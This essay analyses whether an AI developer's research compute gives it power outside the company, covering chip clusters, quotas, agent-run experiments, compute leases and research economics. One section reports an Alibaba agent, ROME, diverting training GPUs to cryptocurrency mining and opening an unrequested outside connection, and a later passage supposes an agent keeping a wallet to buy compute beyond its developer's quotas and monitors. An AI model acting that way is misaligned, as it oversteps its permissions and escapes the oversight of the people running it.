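# Does an AI developer's research compute give power outside the company?

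## What is research compute, and what would count as power?

Research compute is the computing capacity that an AI developer uses for experiments and for training new models, rather than for serving customers. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, buy computing on a scale that few other businesses approach. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that capacity is used to serve customers. Much of the rest is used for tests that nobody outside the company hears about, and AI systems now choose and launch some of those tests.

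Research compute might give whoever holds it leverage over people outside the company, because the models trained with it might help them make money or win votes. A sceptic can point out that access to the compute does neither by itself. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact idea of what research compute is, who gets to use it, and what would count as power.

### Clusters, experiments and training runs

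An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and performs many operations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google makes the TPU, and Amazon makes Trainium. A single accelerator cannot hold a leading model in its memory or train one in a reasonable time, so developers put several into each server and join thousands of servers with very fast network links to form an accelerator cluster. During training, each chip works on a slice of the model or the data and constantly exchanges results with other chips, so the links matter almost as much as the chips.

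The natural unit of compute is the accelerator-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A thousand chips running for 100 hours use 100,000 accelerator-hours, as do 10,000 chips running for 10 hours. New chips do several times the work of old ones, so analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the world's AI compute at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, and thinks most of it probably does not go to the leading developers.

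Developers use much of their part for experiments. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a new way of filtering the text that a model learns from, and trains two small models that differ only in that respect. If the altered one does better, the researcher repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the gain survives. Many ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers come up with ideas, write the code and use compute to run the tests, so the researchers and the compute each limit how useful the other can be.

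In a final training run, the developer commits a large part of a cluster, for weeks or months, to the recipe it chose through experiments. For example, a 30-day run on 50,000 chips would use 36 million accelerator-hours. The run produces a finished model, and using that model is called inference. Answering customers' questions requires inference, and so does the work of the developer's own staff and their AI tools.

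Inference and research overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to the good attempts, so the chips spend much of their time running the model. Customers' conversations can also feed back into training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for making developers' use of compute public, counts internal inference as research whenever it helps to make models more capable. It separates out the customer traffic that a company later trains on, and acknowledges that a crisp definition is hard to give. In the proposal, and for most purposes, whether compute counts as research depends on the aim of the work rather than the kind of calculation.

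### Who gets to use the chips

Developers publish little about their internal rules, but the arrangement on large shared clusters is fairly standard. A person logs in through an account, which usually belongs to a team. The team has a quota, which limits how many chips it may occupy at once or how many accelerator-hours it may use in a month. The person submits a job, which specifies the code, the data, the number of chips and the expected running time. A job scheduler, such as the open-source program Slurm, queues the jobs and starts them as chips come free, following priorities that managers set. An urgent job can displace a less urgent one. A manager can also cancel a running job or cut the team's quota for the next month.

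A researcher who "has" 100,000 accelerator-hours has permission to use chips that belong to the developer, or to a cloud company that rents them to the developer. The permission covers certain uses, and somebody else can withdraw it. These conditions matter because they prevent the researcher from freely trading the hours.

This arrangement needs little change to include agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. Staff give an agent its own account or let it act through theirs. The agent writes the code for an experiment, submits the job, reads the results and submits the next job, all within its compute budget. That budget can be small; nine agents ran a research project on about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

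Agents make it harder to tell who directed a given experiment. An employee may start an agent, which starts four more, one of which launches a training job overnight. Dean and Larsen recommend that every developer log each research job with its owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, along with pointers to the agent that started it and to any jobs and agents it started. An auditor could use these records to trace a chain of agents back to a person. Their invented sample log lists one employee's name beside a single job of 96,000 GPU-hours. The proposal does not describe any company's current practice.

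### How much agents already direct

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026, contains the most detailed public numbers. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

In this estimate, "led" means AL4 ("AI leads") on a scale Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic placed none of the work at AL5 and more than 90% of it at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or above. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents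 from July and compiled about 15,000 research and development tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how much AI took part in each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Claude therefore did the work, investigated it and graded it, which is a reason to treat the 26% with caution, though it may still be right. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a long Korean summary, an outside check would need a method that all developers share and a test of the judge by a third party or by another company's model. The evaluation group METR has since examined how far AI speeds up research at the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the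 evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. The public can read METR's broad conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Another limitation is that the 26% is a share of work, not of chips used. An agent that drafts a research plan may use hardly any chips, while one that launches a large training job uses thousands.

Anthropic separately classified its research compute by purpose for the week of July 13–20 and estimated that about 6% went to safety research. The company calls this estimate conservative because it excludes work that serves both safety and capability, as well as the compute behind its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as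 the share of research compute used by AI-led work. PyTorchKR and IT之家 both describe it as the share of AI-led work's compute that went to safety research. Their reading seems more likely, since they agree with each other and cover the measurements in much more detail.

If EconoTimes is right, agents directed roughly an eighth of Anthropic's research compute that week. On the other two sources' reading, the 12% is safety research's share of the AI-led compute, which only sets an upper limit on the agents' share of the total. For example, if safety research took 12% of the AI-led compute and 6% of the total, the AI-led part could be anywhere from a little to about half of the total, because a larger part would have contained more safety research than the whole company did. On both readings, the agents used enough compute for Anthropic to measure it separately.

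The agents were monitored as they did this. About 30,000 were active at the same time on the company's busiest internal platform, PyTorchKR reports. Automatic monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家, and people reviewed the roughly 50 transcripts a week that the monitors ranked as most serious. No one reviews most of the agents' actions in advance, but whoever runs the monitors can still stop the agents.

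### Power over whom, and in what matter?

In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1979) used "power" for situations in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A large budget alone does not meet this definition. Baldwin insisted that anyone who speaks of power should specify, or at least imply, its domain (the set of people A can influence) and its scope (the matters in which A can influence them). By this standard, "the company is powerful" is incomplete. A complete claim would be that the company has power over its suppliers about delivery dates, or over a legislature about a bill.

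The same demand applies to resources. Baldwin points out that oil and uranium gave nobody power before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for them. How much power a resource confers depends on who might use it on whom, just as whether an architect has enough materials depends on whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. A resource can also be a handicap. Nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with them would lose.

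Baldwin asked why the strong so often fail to get their way against the weak, as the United States had just failed in Vietnam. He called this the paradox of unrealized power. In his view, the bombs and soldiers were real resources, but they were suited to a different contest, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. A more common explanation is that the strong have the right resources but use them badly, out of clumsiness or lack of will.

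Baldwin had two reasons for this preference. First, an analyst who blames the player can never be proved wrong, because any failure can be put down to poor execution. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, a set of encyclopedia entries on the concept, says the trouble with such an explanation is "not that it is wrong, but that it cannot go wrong". Second, the wrong-game explanation leads the analyst to consider the people on the receiving end. Whether a threat works depends on what its target fears. Guzzini gives the example of a gun pointed at someone who wants to die, which gives the gunman no power over that person.

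On this view, the puzzle arises because observers treat resources as more fungible than they are. A resource is fungible if people can freely exchange it for another or use it in another's place. Money is the model case. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory without much difficulty, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack has no market in which to exchange that ability for, say, the leadership of the developing world. Baldwin accepted that fungibility varies, and expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be useful in many situations, and hula hoops in few. But he held that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money. His working rule was therefore to start by assuming that a resource works only in particular situations, and to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it works more widely.

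Baldwin wrote about states, so applying the rule to companies and their computers extends it, though fairly naturally given how general his definition is. Guzzini observes that an analyst who ties power so closely to particular cases gives up most of the ability to predict. Other theorists think the approach leaves too much out. Susan Strange, as Guzzini reports, also counted unintended effects as power, and other writers look at who keeps a question from ever coming up for decision. That last objection has some force for research compute, because when a developer never runs a certain experiment, certain models never exist, and nobody outside the company is in a position to notice or object.

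Baldwin's definition can cover part of this if we can name the people affected and say what they do differently as a result. If we cannot, calling it "power" probably tells the reader little.

### The same hours with three different holders

Suppose the same 100,000 accelerator-hours went in turn to a chief executive, a researcher and an agent. At an assumed price of three dollars an hour, they would be worth $300,000. That is about four minutes of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be a lavish grant for a university laboratory. By Epoch AI's count, the world's stock of AI chips could supply that many hours in 18 seconds.

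The chief executive can move the hours from one team to another, and so get the first team to drop a project it would have liked to continue. She can also offer them to a university group on condition that it studies a problem she cares about, and a group short of chips may well agree. The offer gives her power over people outside the company, with a clear domain (researchers who lack compute) and a clear scope (what they work on for a few months). This power does not extend much further, since no minister would change a regulation for $300,000 worth of chip time. If ministers do listen to her, it is because of her position, which lets her decide about the next million accelerator-hours and much else.

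A researcher who holds the same allotment as a quota can do less with it. He can decide which of his ideas to test. He can also run a colleague's job under his quota and expect help in return, which gives him a little power over the colleagues around him. Outside the company he has almost none. If he sold the hours or lent them to a friend's start-up, he would presumably lose his job and the hours. He can take a result outside if his employer lets him publish, and a striking result could lead other laboratories to change their plans. They would be responding to information rather than to his compute, and Baldwin listed information among the more widely useful resources.

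Suppose the agent's task is to compare training methods, with a compute budget of 100,000 accelerator-hours. It may spend those hours only on jobs that serve the task. It can hand parts of the work to other agents, which will do what it asks, so in a weak sense it gets others to act. It cannot trade the hours for favours, at least while the permissions and monitors work. It is most likely to affect what people do through its report. If the agent writes that method A beats method B, and the staff have no time to rerun the comparison, they may well build the next model with method A. If the agent had chosen different tests, they might have chosen B. The domain of this influence is a handful of employees and its scope is one technical decision, but that decision could end up in a product that many people use.

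The chief executive, the researcher and the agent each have the same amount of compute, but what they can do with it depends almost entirely on the permissions attached. The question of whether research compute is fungible is therefore too vague unless we say who holds it. The chief executive can exchange compute hours much more easily than the researcher can, and the agent can barely exchange them at all.

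### Two sceptical claims

People who doubt that research compute gives a developer power usually conflate two claims. The non-fungibility claim is that research compute is only useful for running experiments and can't be exchanged for anything else. The inertness claim is that it has no political influence, meaning that governments, rivals, customers and voters would act the same way if the developer had less of it.

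Research compute could be non-fungible without being inert, or inert without being non-fungible. In Baldwin's example of nuclear deterrence, the owner can hardly exchange the resource for anything, yet it changes how other states behave. A warehouse full of copper is easy to sell, but a merchant's owning one doesn't change what a parliament does. A critic who shows that developers can rent out their research chips has therefore refuted the non-fungibility claim but not the inertness claim. An actual or feasible trade is enough to refute non-fungibility, while refuting inertness requires evidence that somebody acted differently and a reason to think the compute was why.

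Research compute is politically important because it could give outsiders some control over the developer. Whether it also gives the developer power over outsiders is a separate question. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and as a possible "critical lever" in an effort to slow AI development (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's examples included reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

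Research compute could give a developer power outside the company in several ways. The developer might sell or rent out the capacity and use the money. It might run experiments that lead to better models, and so gain customers or allies in government who would lose a lot by going without them. Baldwin measured dependence by the size of that loss. Whoever runs the experiments might also influence the successor models that come out of them, and through those models everyone who relies on them. And a model kept for internal use might have abilities that matter to outsiders before any release, though an ability gives power only when somebody acts differently because of it.

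The gain may not go to the company as a whole. A few insiders who control the quotas could have their own interests, and agents that launch experiments could steer results in ways their supervisors miss. But an employee or agent may not be able to use every route to power that the company can. Selling capacity is the clearest example, because it requires someone who can sign a contract.

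## Can research compute be turned into money?

Money is the most obvious thing that holders of research compute might want in exchange for it. The non-fungibility claim is true in its most literal sense if none of them can make that exchange. If some can, it matters who they are and what price they get.

The answer depends on what the chips can do and on what the person or agent using them is allowed to do with them. An accelerator that compares two training recipes can, on the same day, answer customers' questions or run another company's programs for a fee. Some developers move chips between tasks many times within a single training run. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese technology company Alibaba on an agent called ROME, describes such a system. At first, all the chips run the model while it attempts its tasks. Once enough attempts have accumulated, the software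 moves some of the chips to training and later moves them back. Running the model often takes up about 70% of this kind of reinforcement learning, so much of the research uses the same sort of calculation that paying customers buy.

Far fewer parties are allowed to sell research compute than are able to. A company that controls its chips faces mostly technical and commercial obstacles to selling time on them, while the main obstacle for an employee or an agent is that they don't have the right to sell it.

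### Moving chips from experiments to customers

The simplest way for a company to turn research compute into money is to take chips away from its researchers and use them to serve customers. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public, gives an idea of how much compute could be moved. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

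A rough calculation gives the same result. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in those six months. That is about 27% of the compute bill and leaves about $6.5 billion, presumably most of it for research. Kahn puts research compute at $9.7 billion, but this can't be right because it exceeds the whole compute bill. A chart by R&D World gives $9.74 billion as Anthropic's total spending on research and development, which would include salaries. The $6.5 billion is also inexact, because the cost of serving customers may include things other than compute, and the company may book the traffic of non-paying users elsewhere.

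Research spending has also grown faster than the cost of serving customers. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting that from the period's compute bill leaves $1.3 billion for everything else. On these figures, spending on everything else grew about fivefold over the year. The whole bill has kept rising since, to $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and nearly $10 billion in the third. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

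In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited usage, which annoyed its customers, many of whom would have used more. Axios reports in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said usage and revenue were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, when the company had planned for tenfold. Anthropic could have relaxed the limits by halting experiments, but judging by the half-year totals, it mostly kept the experiments going and rented more chips. This is fairly good evidence that it could have sold the compute it used for research, since customers were waiting for it, and that managers thought the experiments were worth more than the revenue.

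Anthropic was also under less financial pressure to make the exchange than it would have been a year earlier. It spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing (Parekh, 2026). A developer with the earlier ratio and no investors might well have had to sell.

Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. Multiplying the remaining $6.5 billion by seven would overstate how much the company could raise in this way, because the customers who value the product most have already bought it. To sell several times as much, the company would have to cut its prices or find new uses for its models.

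The hardware is a smaller problem. In a large training run, the slowest chip delays the rest, so the cluster needs uniform chips as well as fast links. When serving customers, a small group of chips holds a copy of the model and answers requests without waiting for other groups, so different groups can use different chips. A cluster built for training can therefore usually serve customers, though one built for serving may train badly. The software has to suit each type of chip, which takes work. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that the company spent years building the software that decides which chips run each job. A developer without such software would be unable to use some of its research chips to serve customers.

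Developers' compute contracts encourage them to sell computing time instead of using it for research, but their customer contracts make this risky. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of compute that the company largely cannot cancel. Other totals range from $475 billion (Kahn) to roughly $800 billion (Parekh), depending partly on whether they include chip leases. Much of this money is due even if the chips are idle, so stopping an experiment saves very little, and selling the time it would have used is almost pure gain. But Kahn points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Anthropic has begun to offer discounts to business customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

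Using research compute to serve customers can also reduce later revenue, a loss that doesn't appear in the current quarter's accounts. Customers pay for a model that earlier experiments produced, and they can move to a rival whose model is better. A developer that used all its research compute to serve customers would have more to sell now, but its product would soon be outdated. So this works well with a small part of the research compute, or with all of it for a short time. How quickly the product would fall behind depends on how much the experiments contribute to the next model.

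### Leasing capacity to a rival

A developer that trains leading models can also rent out its chips, even to a direct competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. Axios reports that the data centre has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. xAI had originally used the cluster for its own model, Grok.

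The terms became public because SpaceX was preparing its own share offering. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months while the capacity came into use. Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. If the fee covered only the 220,000 GPUs in Colossus 1, it would be about $7.80 per GPU-hour. The agreements also cover capacity in a newer cluster, Colossus II, so the real price per GPU-hour is presumably lower.

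Google, which designs its own AI chips and rents out computers itself, also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for compute, Saleem reports in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic*. Anthropic then bought more, and its deals with SpaceX between May and October give it access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini.

The original Anthropic lease, worth about $15 billion a year, alone refutes the non-fungibility claim. A defender of the claim could reply, with some justification, that SpaceX had little research use for the compute it leased out. Saleem writes that xAI was barely using its capacity, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the cluster's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok, though Anthropic could use it for inference.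 A developer whose researchers were queuing for chips would have to give up many more experiments than SpaceX did to lease out its compute.

But this objection is about the price and doesn't make the exchange impossible, just as a family can sell its house even though it needs somewhere to live. Leasing to a rival has another drawback, because the rival uses the chips to win customers the owner wants. The notice period limits that harm by letting SpaceX take the capacity back within three months, but it also means that SpaceX can't count on the money for longer than that.

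Anthropic could probably find customers for its compute if it wanted them. It has at times sought more compute than the cloud providers were willing to supply, Franzen reports, and other developers compete for the same chips. But selling compute would be harder for Anthropic than it was for SpaceX, for two reasons. First, Anthropic rents most of its capacity, and subletting usually requires the owner's consent. Second, demand for compute may fall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three companies that supply computing for AI, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on infrastructure with the revenue it brought in. If a developer needed to sell compute because AI was going badly, others would be trying to sell theirs too.

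### Selling what belongs to someone else

An employee with a compute quota has no authority to lease out the company's chips, and neither does an AI agent. To make money from the chips, either would have to act without permission, and the two familiar ways to do this are mining cryptocurrency and illicitly reselling compute.

Many cryptocurrencies rely on computers around the world to maintain a shared record of who owns which coins. In a process called mining, these computers compete to solve numerical puzzles that are otherwise useless but take a lot of computation, and the first to solve one receives new coins. Most miners join a pool, which divides the winnings according to the work each member contributes. The coins go to a wallet, an account identified by a string of characters instead of a name. Nobody checks who owns the computer, and mining requires no customer or contract, so it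 is attractive to someone who has access to chips but no right to sell time on them.

Resale brings in more per hour but is more trouble. The seller lets an outsider use the chips, or runs a freely available model on them and sells its answers. The buyer needs a connection, a working service and someone to pay. Buyers will also want a discount, since the service could end as soon as an administrator checks the cluster.

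Both methods leave records. The job scheduler logs who occupied which chips and for how long, and a cloud provider sends a bill. A thousand busy chips that produce no experimental results are hard to explain to anyone who looks at the individual jobs, but someone who reads only the totals would probably miss them. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, or about $760 million a week, so half a million dollars' worth of missing chip time would be less than a thousandth of a week's spending. This is a good reason to keep the kind of job-by-job log that Dean and Larsen propose.

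Network traffic is more revealing, because an ordinary training job exchanges most of its data inside the cluster, while a mining program must keep reporting to computers outside it and a buyer of stolen chip time must connect from outside. Security software looks for these patterns. The money can also be traced. Many cryptocurrencies have a public record of every transfer, and the exchanges that turn coins into bank deposits commonly ask for identification. A reseller's customers know how they paid. An employee may be able to avoid leaving one of these traces, but avoiding all of them for long would be difficult.

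### The mining at Alibaba

ROME is the best-documented case of an AI agent apparently trying to turn research compute into money. Alibaba's engineers were training it by reinforcement learning, letting it use tools and run code in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to contain its actions. Their paper, *Let It Flow*, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining.

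The engineers first assumed that they had misconfigured something or that an outsider had broken in. But the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs then showed that the agent had itself started the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in another instance had opened a remote connection from a cloud machine to an address outside the company. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

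The engineers did not name a coin, sum or wallet, so it is unclear what the agent gained. They mention that the mining diverted compute from training, raised Alibaba's bills and created legal and reputational risk. The mining may well have earned almost nothing. Any coins it did earn would have been useless to the agent unless it could reach the wallet again after the training episode ended.

In response, the team sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into categories and built new training examples around them. It hid temptations and traps in otherwise ordinary tasks, for instance by nudging the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut, and paired these tasks with examples of safe conduct. ROME went into use, and Alibaba released it openly.

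The engineers call the mining and the remote connection "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The published evidence, which includes only the team's summary of the logs, doesn't show that the agent wanted compute or money as a means to something else, as "instrumental" suggests. A model trained on large amounts of code and terminal sessions has seen plenty of mining software, and an agent that tries out many commands during training may start such a program without any plan for the proceeds. Whatever the agent's motives, the incident matters for fungibility because an agent with no right to the chips took the first step towards turning research compute into money, and the people in charge initially mistook its activity for a break-in.

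### What a thousand chips are worth for a week

Someone who controls 1,000 accelerators for a week has 168,000 accelerator-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives estimated market prices for late November 2026 of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $10.85 for a B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, though actual deals vary. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, but a seller would be wise to plan on the lower one.

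Mining cryptocurrency can't earn more than renting out the same chips for long, because people would rent chips to mine with until the rewards were split among too many miners for the advantage to last. In practice, mining earns far less. Specialised machines dominate Bitcoin, so an AI accelerator earns practically nothing there. On smaller currencies, it competes with old gaming cards, whose owners keep mining as long as the coins cover the electricity. An H100 under full load draws about 0.7 kilowatts, which costs seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten cents an hour is therefore a reasonable guess at the mining yield, though it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and a jump in the price of a coin could raise it for a while.

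In the table below, the mining yield is that guess, and the illicit resale price assumes a 50% discount on the H100 rate. The last column shows how long Anthropic takes to spend the same amount on compute at $10 billion a quarter.

| Use of the 168,000 hours | Price per hour | Total | Anthropic spends this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out B300s | $10.85 | $1.82 million | 24 minutes |
| Renting out H100s | $2.95 | $496,000 | 6.6 minutes |
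| Illicit resale of H100 time | about $1.48 | $248,000 | 3.3 minutes |
| Mining on H100s | about $0.10 | $16,800 | 13 seconds |

The miner gets about three cents for every dollar of rental value and wastes the rest. To make a million dollars at this rate, he would have to mine on the thousand chips for almost 14 months without anyone noticing. His employer loses the full rental value and the experiments that the chips would have run, which is much more than he gains.

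The claim that research compute can't be turned into money is therefore false for a company that controls its clusters. Like an office building, research compute has a market price and willing renters, though renting it out takes time and doing without it is inconvenient. The claim has some merit only as an objection to the idea that a developer could turn all its compute into money at once and carry on as before.

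A chief executive can make these exchanges on the company's behalf, but the money goes to the company. She benefits through her salary, her shares and whatever she can do with a richer company. To take the money for herself, she would have to steal it, as a junior researcher would, although she would have a better chance of stopping others from checking where it went.

The claim is nearly true for the researcher. He could perhaps make a year's pay or more in a good week by reselling stolen compute, but he would risk his career and a criminal charge. Few people in well-paid jobs would find that tempting, and the money would not make anyone powerful.

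An agent, though, may not need a bank account. If it could keep control of a wallet and find a provider that accepted coins without checking the customer's identity, it could spend the proceeds on more compute. At the prices above, $16,800 buys about 5,700 hours on an H100, so the agent would be exchanging a week on a thousand chips for a week on 34. That is a terrible exchange commercially, but the 34 chips would be outside the developer's quotas and monitoring. Nothing in Alibaba's account suggests that ROME came close to doing this. For agents that work under functioning permissions, the non-fungibility claim is about as reliable as those permissions.

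## How much do experiments improve the next model?

Anthropic's choice to limit customers' usage and keep its experiments running makes sense only if the experiments improve later models enough to make up for the lost revenue. The size of the improvement also affects how much leverage someone can gain by controlling the chips. If the next model would be almost as good with half the experiments, a person who can withhold half the chips has little to bargain with.

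### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose an agent proposes a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. The first comparison with the existing one might use models a thousand times smaller than the next flagship and run on a few dozen chips for a few hours. The agent trains several copies with each optimiser because two runs with the same setup can differ slightly by chance.

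Testing ideas on larger models takes far more compute. In a hypothetical example, a developer might try 1,000 ideas at 100 accelerator-hours each, then the best 50 at 5,000 hours each, then the best five at 200,000 hours each. The total would be 1.35 million hours, with nearly three-quarters spent on the last five ideas. The developer has to pick those five, often based on small differences in test results.

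Even the largest of these tests is much smaller than the final training run, so researchers extrapolate. They train models of several sizes, plot each model's error against the compute used to train it, and extend the curve, called a scaling law, to the size they intend to build. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team does this work to try to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the compute, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

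The researchers then test the successful changes together, because two changes that each help on their own may interfere with each other. After that, they finalize the recipe and start the training run. An idea that isn't ready by then usually has to wait for a later model.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sometimes called successful ideas of this kind "compute multipliers". An idea with a multiplier of 1.2 makes 100 chips as useful as 120 were before. Multipliers compound, so six such ideas roughly triple the value of a training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, which would make six such ideas worth about a year of progress. At that rate, a run of 36 million accelerator-hours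 with this year's recipe would produce as good a model as 108 million hours with last year's.

### What more chips would add

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a simple formula for how fast this kind of progress goes, and Tadepalli adopts it:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the work of researchers and agents. Compute means the chips that run experiments, excluding the final training run. Labour, compute and progress all start at 1. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas production function.

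If the developer doubles its compute and changes nothing else, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. New ideas would then multiply the value of a training run by about 4.5 in a year that would otherwise have tripled it. If the developer loses a tenth of its compute, progress slows by about 5%, the year's multiplier drops from 3 to 2.85, and the team needs about 18 extra days to catch up. The effect is smaller than the change in compute because researchers run their most promising experiments first, so the last tenth of the chips tests the least promising ideas.

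The exponents are rough, but Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter about equally gives similar answers. A more important assumption is that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Under the equation, a team with a fixed cluster could speed up a hundredfold if it had enough clever agents, since they could plan each experiment better and learn more from it. That may be too optimistic, because at some point the agents would have more good ideas than the cluster could test.

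Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1. Below 1 the inputs are complements, like drivers and buses, and a surplus of one does little good without the other. Above 1 they are substitutes. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes:

progress = 1 ÷ (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

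As labour grows without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero. If compute stays at 1, progress cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2 times the original pace.

| Labour | Compute | Progress, elasticity 0.5 | Progress, elasticity 1 (Greenblatt) | Progress, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.98 | 3.55 | 4.79 |
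| 10 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 3.38 | 4.69 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.22 | No limit | No limit |

With labour at its starting level, losing a tenth of the chips reduces research output by about 5% in every column, whatever the elasticity. Once agents have multiplied labour by ten, the same loss reduces output by 9% if labour and chips are complements, 5% in Greenblatt's formula and 2% if they are substitutes. Better agents could therefore make the person who allocates chips either more or less important, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

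For most holders, the leverage is small in every column. The agent from the earlier example, with its 100,000 accelerator-hours, controls about one part in 22,000 of the research compute that Anthropic bought in the first half of 2026. By Greenblatt's formula, taking those hours away would delay six months of research by about five minutes. This assumes an average experiment. A few experiments matter far more, but a manager who knew that one of them was at stake would find other chips for it. A chief executive who can move a third of the research compute can make a real threat, because by the same formula, withdrawing that much would slow progress by about 17%.

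Agents also run on chips, so compute can supply research labour as well as experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, therefore treats the compute for running agents and the compute for experiments as separate inputs. In the extreme case where agents do all the research, chips supply both the labour and the experiments, and the two exponents in Greenblatt's formula add up to 1. Losing a tenth of all the chips would then slow progress by a tenth. Whoever allocates compute would decide both how much work the agents do and how many experiments they run.

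### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to investigate whether agents have already multiplied labour, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

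The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

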